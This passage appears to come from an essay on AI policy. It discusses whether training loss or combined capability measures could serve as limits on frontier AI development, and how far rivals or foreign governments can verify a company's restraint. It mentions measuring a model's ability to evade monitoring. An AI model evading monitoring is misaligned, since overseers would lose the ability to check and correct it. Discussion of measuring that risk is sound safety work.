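Under a limit on loss, GPT-4.5 would have counted as the most advanced of these models, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Developers can also shift the measured loss by changing how they train a model or format the test. And a limit would push them toward the second stage of training, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' losses fall but not the losses themselves. A rival therefore can't use the published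 losses to work out who is ahead.

Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others. The main difficulty is that the most useful measures may be the hardest to publish. Anthropic, for example, redacted material from METR's report on research speed. A foreign government that wanted to check a company's restraint would have to accept the remaining figures from that same company.

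Foreign readers nevertheless learned a good deal about Anthropic's hidden lead from Kaplan's charts. Within hours, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, had identified three unreleased models, from August, September and November. It noted that the November model was markedly better than Fable 5.2, the best that Anthropic had released. Chinese officials could learn from this roughly how fast the company was moving, but not how it trained the models or whether the charts left anything out.
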